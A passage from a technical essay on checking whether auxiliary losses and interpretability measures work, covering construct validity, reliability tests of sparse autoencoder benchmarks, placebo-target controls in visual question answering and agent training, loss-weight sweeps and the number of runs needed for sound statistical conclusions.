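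Sparsity, independence and selectivity describe how a model arranges its information, and measurements of them depend on which coordinates the researcher examines. A second metric with a different formula can catch faults such as an added constant. A search over linear combinations of the coordinates shows whether the old structure survives in other directions, and separate results for each layer show which layers it survives in. If each coordinate is meant to match a real factor, such as an object's size, the researcher also needs data in which the factors are known, because a rotated set of independent coordinates can score just as well on any measure that doesn't use those factors.

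## Checking that the test itself is valid

An independent measure can be as misleading as the loss it is supposed to check. It may give the same model noticeably different scores on different runs, or consistent scores that depend on something other than the target property. Researchers can rarely compare it with a perfect measure, because if they had one, they would use it instead.

Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as anxiety, which they call constructs and which no single observation defines. A test has construct validity to the extent that the evidence supports reading its score as a measure of the construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic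 ambition. Its scores also correlate with an existing anxiety scale (0.68) and with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. A test of ambition should have shown some correlation with career aims, so anxiety is the better explanation, although no single correlation would have been enough to show this.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into two requirements. Measures of the same trait should agree even if they use different methods (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). In one of their datasets, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably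 reflected a general opinion of each child more than courtesy. Repeating the ratings would not have revealed this, because they were consistent, with a reliability of 0.82.

Agreement between measures is useful evidence only if at least one of them is valid. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, warn that comparing a score with others that nobody has properly validated can create a false sense of security. Two scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending will tend to agree if both rely on arrest records, but both will miss crimes that led to no arrest.

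*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) has a similar problem. It scores sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how their latents respond to pairs of contrasting stories, and validates the score by its rank correlation with SAEBench's interpretability scores (1 if both put the SAEs in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite). The correlation was 0.55 at first. Subtracting a sparsity term, with a weight chosen to maximise agreement with SAEBench, raised it to 0.71. The higher figure is therefore partly a result of the tuning, and the CE-Bench score may share any faults of SAEBench's. The sparsity term also makes the score less independent of training, which already rewards sparsity.

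### Six measures and five requirements

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench:

- Sparse probing selects the $k$ latents most informative about an attribute, such as whether a text is in French, and trains a probe on those latents alone. High accuracy at a small $k$ means that a few latents carry the attribute.
- sae-probes does the same with 113 data sets instead of five, and tunes each probe by cross-validation.
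- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe for profession, trained on texts in which profession and gender always go together. It sets the $N$ latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much this improves the probe on balanced texts.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) sets to zero the $N$ latents that matter most to a probe for one profession, and compares the damage to that probe with the damage to probes for other professions.
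- Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe a latent and another to predict from the description which new texts will activate it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework of Jacobs and Wallach to language models used as judges in this way.
- RAVEL alters latents to change one fact, such as the country that the model places Paris in, and checks that other facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.

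According to Chanin, a good measure should:

1. follow the true quality of SAEs wherever researchers know it;
2. rise as an SAE trains;
3. give the same SAE nearly the same score on every run;
4. separate different SAEs by much more than its own fluctuations;
5. rank SAEs the same way under settings that should not matter, such as the value of $N$.

No single experiment can test all five, so Chanin ran each measure repeatedly on one fixed SAE, tracked the scores during training, and compared three of the measures with the ground truth on synthetic data.

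### Repeating a measurement on one fixed model

Karvonen and colleagues required SAEBench's measures to be deterministic and reproducible. Fixing the seed achieves this, but only by repeating the same random choices every time. To see how much those choices matter, Chanin ran each measure with five different seeds on an SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

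| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N = 500$ | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N = 50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
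| TPP, $N = 500$ | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

TPP's coefficient of variation of 23% is partly due to its low mean, since its standard deviation is about the same as that of SCR with $N = 500$. The coefficient also varies between SAEs. For TPP with $N = 50$, it was 18%, 7.3% and 5.7% on three others.

The last column gives the smallest difference between two SAEs that a researcher can trust after measuring each of them once. Suppose that both are equally good and that each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$. If the errors are also normally distributed and $\sigma$ is known, chance produces a difference larger than $1.96 \times \sqrt2\,\sigma = 2.77\,\sigma$ in only 5% of comparisons. But here the researcher has only an estimate $s$ from five runs, which could easily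 be too low. Student's $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2}\; s \approx 3.93\, s.$$

Suppose that a new auxiliary loss raises an SAE's score on SCR with $N = 500$ from 0.35 to 0.41. With $s = 0.022$, the threshold is $3.93 \times 0.022 = 0.086$, so the difference of 0.06 could easily be noise. Averaging several runs of the measure lowers the threshold. For $S$ runs on each SAE, the formula is

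$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S},$$

which gives about $2.27\,s$ for three runs and $1.46\,s$ for five. (Chanin prints $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, which do not follow from the formula.) If the difference were still 0.06 after three runs on each SAE, it would exceed the new threshold of 0.050.

This calculation covers only measurement noise. It can show that one trained SAE scores higher than another, but showing that the auxiliary loss caused the improvement also requires retraining both versions with several seeds.

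### Following the scores through training

For the second experiment, Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, using two architectures with either 50 or 100 active latents per token. Chanin calculated every measure at up to 28 checkpoints. Scores for both kinds of sparse probing and for automated interpretability rose during training for all four SAEs. SCR and TPP fell with $N = 500$. For all four SAEs, TPP rose with $N = 10$ but fell with $N = 50$, so a researcher could report either progress or decline by choosing $N$.

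Chanin treats a falling score as a clear sign of a bad measure. This assumes that longer training makes an SAE better, which a researcher who distrusts the loss can't take for granted. The fall is some evidence against TPP, but the disagreement between values of $N$ is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these. Chanin also trained four variants of one architecture that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each, and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the variant, the training seed and the checkpoint. The variant accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven of 34 scores. Four of these were among SAEBench's core measures, such as reconstruction error, and the others were sae-probes with $k = 1$ and $k = 5$ and one of RAVEL's scores. With $N = 10$,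 the variant with the best SCR score was different for each of the three seeds, and the same was true of TPP. For each metric, this would happen 37.5% of the time by chance, so the result alone is weak evidence.

The measures also agreed less on similar SAEs. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four variants. The measures may be too noisy, or the variants may hardly differ in the properties that matter. The variants did differ in reconstruction error, which ranked them in the same order for every seed.

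Reconstruction error distinguished SAEs better than any of the six measures, but it isn't a good independent measure because it is the loss that training lowers. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that one architecture, Matching Pursuit, achieved better reconstruction by exploiting overlaps between features without learning the features. A measure can therefore be precise, improve during training and separate different models, yet still lead to the wrong conclusion.

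### Synthetic data with 16,384 known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate artificial activations from features they choose themselves, because nobody has a list of the true features of a language model. Each of the 16,384 features is a direction in a 768-dimensional space. They can't all be at right angles to each other in so few dimensions, and the absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15 on average.

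To generate one activation vector, the program draws a random set of features. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. The program then applies a hierarchy to the 10,880 features that form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of the same parent can be active, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. This leaves about 34 active features on average. Finally, the program gives each active feature a random strength. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results and a constant offset, as an SAE's decoder does.

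The SAE trains on these activations alone. Researchers can then compare it with the true features in two ways. To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), they pair each dictionary vector with a different true direction, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and average the absolute cosines. F1 measures whether each latent is active on the right inputs. If a latent is active on 100 inputs, 60 of which contain its feature, its precision is 0.6. If the feature occurs in 80 inputs in total, the latent's recall is $60/80 = 0.75$. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.67.

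Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five architectures at seven levels of L0. The table gives the rank correlation between their scores on synthetic versions of three measures and their true quality:

| Measure | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one feature, $k = 1$ | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing for one feature, $k = 16$ | 0.49 | −0.22 |
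| Sparse probing for combinations of features, $k = 16$ | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, $N = 500$ | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, $N = 500$ | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing follows MCC fairly well but F1 less closely. Chanin counted a measure as successful if it followed either one, which is a lenient standard. A probe can learn its own threshold for each latent, so sparse probing does not penalise a latent that is weakly active too often. It is also poor at distinguishing good SAEs from mediocre ones. With $k = 16$, its accuracy for single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

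With $N = 500$, better SAEs tend to get lower SCR scores under both definitions of quality. The fall in SCR scores during training could therefore have come from a real fault in the measure.

These correlations were calculated across SAEs with different values of L0, and MCC tended to rise slightly with L0. A score that depended only on L0 could therefore have correlated with MCC without measuring how well the SAE had learned the features. Karvonen and colleagues had advised comparing SAEs at several levels of sparsity, because many of their measures depend strongly on it. Calculating the correlation separately for each level of L0 would show how much of the agreement remains.

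### Oracles and negative controls

A researcher can also test a measure on a few models whose quality is already known. An oracle is a model built to have the property perfectly, so it should get the best score. A negative control is a case in which a valid measure should find nothing.

Chanin's oracle has the first 4,096 true directions as its dictionary, and each latent is active exactly when its feature is, so its MCC and F1 are both 1. At the standard setting of $N = 10$, the oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that the oracle stores each feature in a single latent. If the unwanted attribute is one feature, removing ten latents also removes nine other features, some of which the probe may need.

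Features that the SAE cannot contain provide a negative control. An SAE with 4,096 latents cannot have a separate latent for each of 16,384 features, and Chanin assumes that it learns roughly the 4,096 most common ones. A score for the remaining features should not depend on how well the SAE has learned the common ones. With $N = 10$, however, TPP had a correlation of 0.42 with MCC on the features that the SAE should lack, compared with −0.03 on those it should contain. For sparse probing, the correlation on missing features was only 0.19 with $k = 16$, but it rose to about 0.7 in two variants of the synthetic data. Chanin attributes this to the fact that a probe can sometimes predict a missing feature from latents for related ones. The control therefore works best when the missing features are hard to predict from the rest.

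Two deliberately damaged SAEs serve as further controls. One has random weights, with a threshold that gives it the same L0 as the original. The other keeps the trained encoder but has a shuffled decoder, so each latent has another latent's dictionary vector. Chanin tested both on a real language model, using a smaller version of some of the measures:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
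|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder doesn't change the first three measures, because they use only the latents' activations. They are still useful for finding which inputs activate a latent. But they can't support a claim about the dictionary vectors, for example that adding one to a model's activations will change the model's behaviour predictably.

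The random SAE's accuracy was about 0.74 on both kinds of sparse probing, so a respectable-looking score may require no learning. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whom Chanin cites, report that random baselines can even match trained SAEs on some measures. Noise is therefore better judged against the gap between the trained and random SAEs than by the coefficient of variation, which can make a metric look too reliable. In this test, the standard deviation of automated interpretability was 0.010, which is only about 1% of the trained SAE's score but 10% of that gap.

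SCR and TPP pass both of these tests, even though they failed on synthetic data. Detecting a wrecked SAE is much easier than ranking several working ones, so a researcher also needs controls with small, known differences in quality.

Similar controls are possible for other properties. If an auxiliary loss is meant to remove an attribute from a representation, a researcher can add the attribute's label to the representation as an extra number and check that the attacking classifier can recover the attribute. Adding more and more noise to that number shows how faint a trace the classifier can detect. Giving each example the representation of another example, chosen at random, should reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance.

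### What the synthetic data may leave out

The synthetic activations are sums of fixed directions, which is the structure that SAEs assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test, since an SAE that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real language model. The same reasoning applies to measures. Failing on the synthetic data is strong evidence against SCR and TPP, but sparse probing could pass and still be misleading on a real model whose features are not simple directions.

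The argument that the benchmark is realistic is also partly circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the benchmark reproduces patterns seen in language models, such as the high quality of Matryoshka SAEs despite their poor reconstruction. But some of the evidence for those patterns comes from SAEBench, and Chanin then uses the synthetic data to test SAEBench's measures.

The results also depend on details of the synthetic data. Across four versions of the data, the correlation between SCR with $N = 10$ and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Chanin takes this as further evidence that SCR is unreliable, but three of the versions had only five trained SAEs each. With five SAEs, swapping two adjacent SAEs in one ranking changes the coefficient by at least 0.1, so these values are rough.

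The synthetic test could not include automated interpretability, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model to alter. Their low noise at some settings is not evidence that they measure the right thing. A researcher who uses them still has to rely on the kind of evidence that Campbell and Fiske asked for. For automated interpretability, this could mean checking that the scores agree with people's judgements of the same latents and don't simply reflect how often each latent is active.

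## Training on a meaningless target as a control

A model trained with an auxiliary loss may have the target property, according to a valid measure, and also do better on new data than a model trained without the loss. The property may not have caused the improvement, because any extra term in the objective changes training in other ways. It competes with the main loss, which can stop the model from fitting quirks of the training data. It may also keep the weights or gradients small, and it often comes with extra updates. Any of these effects can improve a model, regardless of what the term was meant to teach it.

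Ross's loss for human explanations shows this confound in its simplest form. If a person marked every input as irrelevant, the marks would contain no information, and the loss would be a plain penalty on input gradients. Ross notes that such a penalty can improve generalisation on its own. An improvement with real marks might therefore not depend on which inputs the person marked.

Four comparison runs help to separate the explanations:

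- No auxiliary loss ($\lambda = 0$), with the same number of updates on the same examples. This shows whether the loss helps at all.
- A placebo target, random or shuffled, with the same loss function and weight. This shows how much of the benefit depends on the real target.
- The reversed target, for instance one that marks the relevant inputs as irrelevant. If the property causes the benefit, this run should do worse than the placebo.
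- A generic regulariser of matched strength, such as a penalty on large weights that lowers training accuracy by the same amount. This shows whether a simpler method would do as well.

A researcher who tunes $\lambda$ only for the real target gives it an unfair advantage, so every run needs the same search over settings.

If $A$ is accuracy on new data, the total benefit splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{real}} - A_0 = (A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{placebo}}) + (A_{\text{placebo}} - A_0).$$

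The first bracket is the part of the effect that depends on the target's content, and the second is the effect of the loss with a meaningless target. Both matter because a placebo can make the model worse. If the placebo lowers accuracy by 3 points and the real target leaves it unchanged, the real target beats the placebo by 3 points but is no better than training without the auxiliary loss.

### Rewarding attention to the wrong part of the image

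The best-known test of this kind comes from visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image, such as "Is this food sweet?" Models often guess from the question alone. The VQA-CPv2 data set exposes this guessing because the common answers differ between its training and test sets. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set.

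HINT and SCR are two auxiliary losses meant to make a model base its answers on the image. Both use gradients to measure how sensitive an answer's score is to each image region. HINT penalises the model if these sensitivities rank the regions differently from people's ratings of their importance. SCR penalises it if the correct answer's score is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, or if the region that most influences the correct answer influences a wrong answer even more.

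Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, fine-tuned a trained model with each loss. They used the human importance scores, the reversed scores (one minus the human score), random scores that stayed fixed, and random scores that they redrew on every pass through the data. Before fine-tuning, the model had an accuracy of 84.0% on the training set and 40.1% on the test set. The table gives the averages over five runs:

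| Target | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Reversed scores | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

With the fixed random scores as the placebo, only 0.1 points of HINT's 8.1-point gain depend on the human scores, and the other 8.0 don't. None of SCR's 9.0-point gain depends on them. The reversed scores alone would have left some doubt, because they contain as much information as the human scores, and a model might benefit from it in either direction. The random scores remove this doubt, particularly the redrawn ones, which give the model nothing consistent to learn.

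Shrestha and colleagues think the losses help by making the model forget which answers were common in training. The drop of 8 to 14 points in training accuracy fits this explanation, and so do the results for different kinds of question. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with HINT and 70.3% with SCR. On questions with a number as the answer, which often require the model to find and count objects, accuracy went from 12.0% to 13.8% with HINT and 11.5% with SCR. On VQAv2, a data set in which the common answers are the same in training and validation, both losses reduced validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

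They also tried a penalty that uses no image regions. It adds a second cross-entropy term that treats every possible answer as wrong. Suppose an answer is correct with probability $q$ and the model gives it a score of $p$. With equal weights, the expected loss is

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p) - \log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = q/2$. At the exact optimum, the penalty would halve every score and leave the ranking of the answers unchanged. Yet in practice it raised test accuracy to 48.9% when they applied it to a fixed 1% of the training data, while training accuracy fell only to 78.0%. A generic regulariser therefore did as well as the grounding losses and cost less training accuracy.

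Shrestha and colleagues don't report a control run that fine-tuned the model for equally long with $\lambda = 0$. Some of the gain may therefore come from further training alone, which is another explanation that doesn't involve grounding.

Their significance tests are also weaker than they look, because they measure variation between questions, not between training runs. The researchers drew 5,000 non-overlapping subsets of the test questions, averaged each subset's accuracy over the five runs, and compared the variants with Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances. The p-values were at least 0.3 for comparisons between different targets, and rounded to zero for comparisons between each variant and the original model. If the standard deviation between runs was one point, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two averages of five runs would be about ±1.5 points. That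 is far smaller than a gain of 8 or 9 points, so the main conclusion holds unless the runs varied much more than this.

However, similar totals can hide differences between types of question. SCR with random scores did better than SCR with human scores on yes/no questions (74.7% against 70.3%) but worse on questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number (45.1% against 48.0%). The human scores may have helped a little with these questions.

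### Slightly better grounding

The human scores did improve grounding, but only slightly. Shrestha and colleagues called a correct answer improperly grounded if the region that most influenced it was not among the three that people found most relevant. The share of correct answers that were improperly grounded was lower with the human scores than with any placebo, but it was still 70.24% for HINT and 80.22% for SCR. The gain in accuracy came from something other than better grounding.

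The placebos can also be used to check for the property, as well as the benefit. Fine-tuning with HINT raised the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human scores from 0.011 to 0.102. Using random scores instead raised it to between 0.051 and 0.057, so roughly half of the increase did not depend on the human scores. With SCR, the correlation was higher after training on the reversed scores (0.058) than on the human ones (0.034), so on this measure the human scores did not help SCR.

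None of the models was well grounded, so the study could not test whether good grounding would help.

### Later tests of explanation losses

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combines four auxiliary losses in a method that does depend on the real target. The sufficiency loss trains the model to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone, and the uncertainty loss trains it not to answer confidently when those regions are hidden. The invariance loss penalises sensitivity to irrelevant regions, and the alignment loss rewards sensitivities that resemble the human scores. On test data with a different distribution of answers, the method was up to 4.7 points more accurate than the earlier methods and a model without the extra supervision. Ying and colleagues report no such improvement with random supervision.

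A placebo for the sufficiency loss can harm the model, because hiding random regions may hide the object that the question is about. A method could therefore beat the placebo and still be no better than the model without the supervision, but this method beat both. The result applies to the four losses together, so it doesn't show which of them needs the human scores.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested similar losses one at a time. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square that usually matched the class. The sufficiency loss raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 points on average. The invariance and alignment losses raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of the explanation that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points. Dembinsky and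 colleagues chose each loss's weight by accuracy on these same test images, which makes the gains look larger. They leave training on deliberately uninformative explanations to future work. Without that comparison, even the 1.6 points could be due to general regularisation.

### Random words as a prediction target

A recent preprint contains a more complete set of controls for a different kind of loss. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, used reinforcement learning to train language models to complete household tasks in a text-based environment called ALFWorld. The auxiliary loss trained the model to predict features of what it would observe next. The table gives the success rates of a model with 4 billion parameters on 140 tasks, for one seed:

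| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No auxiliary loss | 42.9% |
| No auxiliary loss, twice as many passes over each batch | 48.6% |
| Real observations | 68.6% |
| Observations shuffled between situations | 81.4% |
| Random words in the usual format | 87.1% |
| Random words without the format | 67.9% |

Extra computation explains little of the gain. Random noise in the gradients did not help either. In evaluations during training, the run with noise succeeded 43.2% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the run without an auxiliary loss. Wang concludes that the auxiliary updates act as a regulariser and that the content of the predictions contributes nothing measurable to the gain.

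With an 8-billion-parameter model, the target's content may have affected the risk of collapse. Two of three runs with the real target collapsed to a 0% success rate, while the third reached 85.0%. The only run with shuffled targets reached 79.3%. But if shuffled runs also collapsed two times in three, a single run would avoid collapse a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that the real target caused the collapses.

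### How many runs a null result needs

A placebo that does as well as the real target is only convincing if the experiment could have detected a difference. Wang trained the 4-billion-parameter model with three seeds per target, and the evaluations during training gave these success rates:

| Seed | No auxiliary loss | Real target | Shuffled target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 69.3% | 76.0% |
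| 42 | 39.1% | 63.5% | 60.4% |
| 96 | 51.6% | 50.0% | 48.9% |
| Mean | 46.7% | 60.9% | 61.8% |

The real target's average gain is 14.2 points, and the shuffled target's is 0.8 points higher. The 95% confidence interval for the real target's advantage over the shuffled one runs from −28 to 26 points. Comparing runs with the same seed cancels some of the variation between seeds and narrows the interval to between −14 and 12 points. Even so, these runs do not rule out that most of the 14-point gain depends on the real target. The other placebos make that less likely, since random words in the usual format averaged 70.6% over the same three seeds.

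Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 44 runs per target, or about seven if the runs share seeds and the differences vary as little as they did here. Three differences give only a rough estimate of that variation, so seven may be too few. It is best to decide before training how small a difference would matter, and to report the interval instead of only saying that the difference was not significant.

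### Removing, unpairing and reweighting a loss

A placebo target may also carry useful information, as an ablation study of depth routing shows. In depth routing, a small network called a gate sends each token through either a layer's full computation or a path that needs much less computation. In *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing*, Lin (2026) trained gates for four layers of a 157.5-million-parameter language model, keeping the rest of the model, which was already trained, fixed. Half the tokens took the full path in each of the four layers.

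One of Lin's gates contains a predictor that forecasts the result of each path for a token. An alignment loss trains the forecasts to match a compressed version of the actual results. Two more auxiliary losses, called utility and rank, train the gate's scores to match estimates of how much each token gains from the full computation. Lin ran each of these ablations with three seeds:

- Removing the alignment loss raised the best validation loss by 0.0121. The forecasts for the two paths became almost identical, with a distance of about 0.005 between them, so the gate had almost nothing to compare.
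- Unpairing the alignment loss, by giving each token the results of another token, raised the validation loss by only 0.0030. The forecasts stayed 0.82 to 0.90 apart.
- Reweighting the alignment loss, from 1 to 0.25 or 2, made almost no difference.
- Removing the utility and rank losses improved the validation loss by about 0.0018 and cut training time from 2.87 to 1.75 hours.

The unpaired target preserved about three quarters of the alignment loss's benefit. This benefit need not have come from general regularisation, because shuffling changed which token a result came from but still matched each forecast with a result from the same path. The predictor could therefore still learn how the two paths differ on average, which is probably what kept the forecasts apart. Randomly swapping results between the two paths as well would test this explanation.

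Lin also trained a simpler gate without a predictor. The table gives the best validation loss for both gates:

| | With utility and rank losses | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gate with predictor | 5.0614 | 5.0597 |
| Simple gate | 5.0636 | 5.0589 |

The predictor and its alignment loss appear helpful in the first column but not in the second. The simplest gate did best without any of these three losses, but someone who only removed one component from the full recipe would conclude that the alignment loss was necessary. Lin suggests that the alignment loss may mainly compensate for harm done by the other two, but has not tested this directly.

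It is also unclear why those two losses do harm. The cause may be that their estimates assume every later layer applies the full computation to every token, which is not how the model runs. But Lin never varied the losses' weights, so they may have been too high. The differences are also small, and three seeds on one small model are weak evidence about larger models.

### Building a stricter placebo

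Shuffling can also leave many targets unchanged. If 90% of the answers in a data set are "yes", a random shuffle gives an example its original answer 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). A model trained on the shuffled answers still learns that "yes" is common.

*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes a stricter control for models that learn from another model's choices. The control reuses the same chosen words at the same frequencies, keeps the difficulty of the prompts comparable, and requires the new choices to agree with the original ones on only half the prompts. This isn't always possible. With 90 "yes" answers and 10 "no" answers, any rearrangement leaves at least 80 of the 100 unchanged. A researcher can then use a more balanced subset of the data, or replace some answers and accept that their frequencies will change.

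## Varying the strength of the loss and following the effect

A sweep varies the weight $\lambda$ of the auxiliary loss and keeps its real target, whereas a placebo test changes the target and keeps the strength the same. If the target property causes the claimed benefit, the property and the benefit should change together as $\lambda$ rises, at least until the auxiliary loss starts to harm the main task.

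About five values of $\lambda$ are enough to see a pattern, provided that one of them is zero and each has several seeds. Values that grow by a constant factor, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, usually cover the range from negligible to harmful. Each run gives four readings:

- the computed term, without its weight and on held-out data;
- the independent measure of the target property;
- performance on the main task;
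- the claimed benefit.

If the claimed benefit is accuracy on new data, the main-task loss on the training data shows how well the model is learning its main task. Without this measurement, a benefit that disappears at high $\lambda$ is hard to interpret, because the model may have stopped learning that task.

| What improves as $\lambda$ rises | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Term, property and benefit | The claim may be right, or $\lambda$ may cause the property and the benefit separately | Change the property by another method |
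| Term only | The model has lowered the loss without gaining the property, or the measure is too noisy | Measure the noise, then look for other ways to lower the loss |
| Term and property | The property doesn't cause the benefit here, or a cost to the main task cancels it | Compare models with equal main-task performance |
| Term and benefit | The loss helps in some other way, such as general regularisation | Train on a placebo target |

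The relationship between a loss's weight and its effect can change partway through a sweep. When Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity, a moderate weight raised accuracy, but a larger one reduced selectivity further and eliminated the accuracy gain. A single correlation over the whole range would hide this change, so it is best to plot the results before calculating one.

### The same weight can exert very different pressure

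*Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* compares three auxiliary losses for a classifier that assigns each video frame to one of 1,296 classes. One is ordinary cross-entropy. The other two, generalised and symmetric cross-entropy, are less sensitive to wrong labels. At $\lambda = 25$, both gave a clearly lower word error rate than ordinary cross-entropy, which did worse than no auxiliary loss.

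However, the three losses push on the model with very different force. If the model gives the correct class a probability of $p$, the gradient on that class's raw score has size $1 - p$ for cross-entropy and $p^{0.7}(1-p)$ for the generalised version. At the start of training $p$ is about 1/1,296, so the gradients are 0.999 and 0.0066, a difference of about 150 times. For symmetric cross-entropy the gradient is 0.100. The researchers therefore retrained with cross-entropy at lower weights, chosen to match the initial gradients of the other two losses:

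| Auxiliary loss | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ × initial gradient | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24.8% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.166 | 0.17 | 24.8% |
| Generalised | 25 | 0.17 | 23.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 2.508 | 2.51 | 23.4% |
| Symmetric | 25 | 2.51 | 23.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 25 | 25.0 | 26.7% |

Matching reduced the advantage of the generalised loss from 2.8 points to 0.9, and that of the symmetric loss from 3.7 to 0.4. Each row comes from a single run, and the standard deviation between runs at $\lambda = 25$ was 0.2 to 0.8 points, so the remaining differences could be noise.

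The match also holds only at the start of training, and no fixed pair of weights would keep the gradients equal throughout. When $p$ reaches 0.5, the unweighted gradients differ by a factor of only 1.6, so the generalised loss at $\lambda = 25$ has a gradient about 90 times as large as that of cross-entropy at 0.166.

Plotting the property and the benefit against the auxiliary loss's value at the end of training gives a better comparison than plotting them against $\lambda$. Losses with different units need a common scale. For example, generalised cross-entropy with $q = 0.7$ can't exceed 1.43, while ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the researcher could compute ordinary cross-entropy for all the models. The plot against $\lambda$ is still useful because the researcher chooses $\lambda$ but only observes the final loss, and a lucky seed could improve both the final loss and the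 benefit.

### How many runs a correlation needs

Researchers often summarise a sweep by the correlation $r$ between the property and the benefit. For $n$ independent runs, the usual test computes

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}.$$

With seven runs, a correlation must be at least 0.75 in either direction to reach $p = 0.05$ ($|t| > 2.57$). If the true correlation is 0.5, seven runs will give a significant result only about 20% of the time, so Kim's seven runs could not settle whether weight overlap and activation overlap are related.

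The number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation $r$ is approximately

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2.$$

For $r = 0.5$, the inverse hyperbolic tangent is 0.549 and $n$ is about 29. Detecting a correlation of 0.8 takes about 10 runs, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85.

Runs that share a value of $\lambda$ don't count as independent in this formula. Suppose a sweep has four values of $\lambda$, and the average property and average benefit have a correlation of 0.6 across them, which gives $p = 0.40$. If the researcher trains eight seeds at each value and the seeds make almost no difference, the correlation is still 0.6, but a test that treats all 32 runs as independent gives $p = 0.0003$. The extra runs reproduce the four averages but don't add any new values of $\lambda$. Runs that share a seed across values of $\lambda$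 aren't independent either.

### When the weight causes both the property and the benefit

Even a strong correlation from enough runs doesn't show that the property causes the benefit. Mediation analysis separates the effect of $\lambda$ that passes through the property from the effect that takes other routes. In the simplest version, the property $P$ and the benefit $B$ are

$$P = a\lambda + u, \qquad B = c\lambda + bP + v,$$

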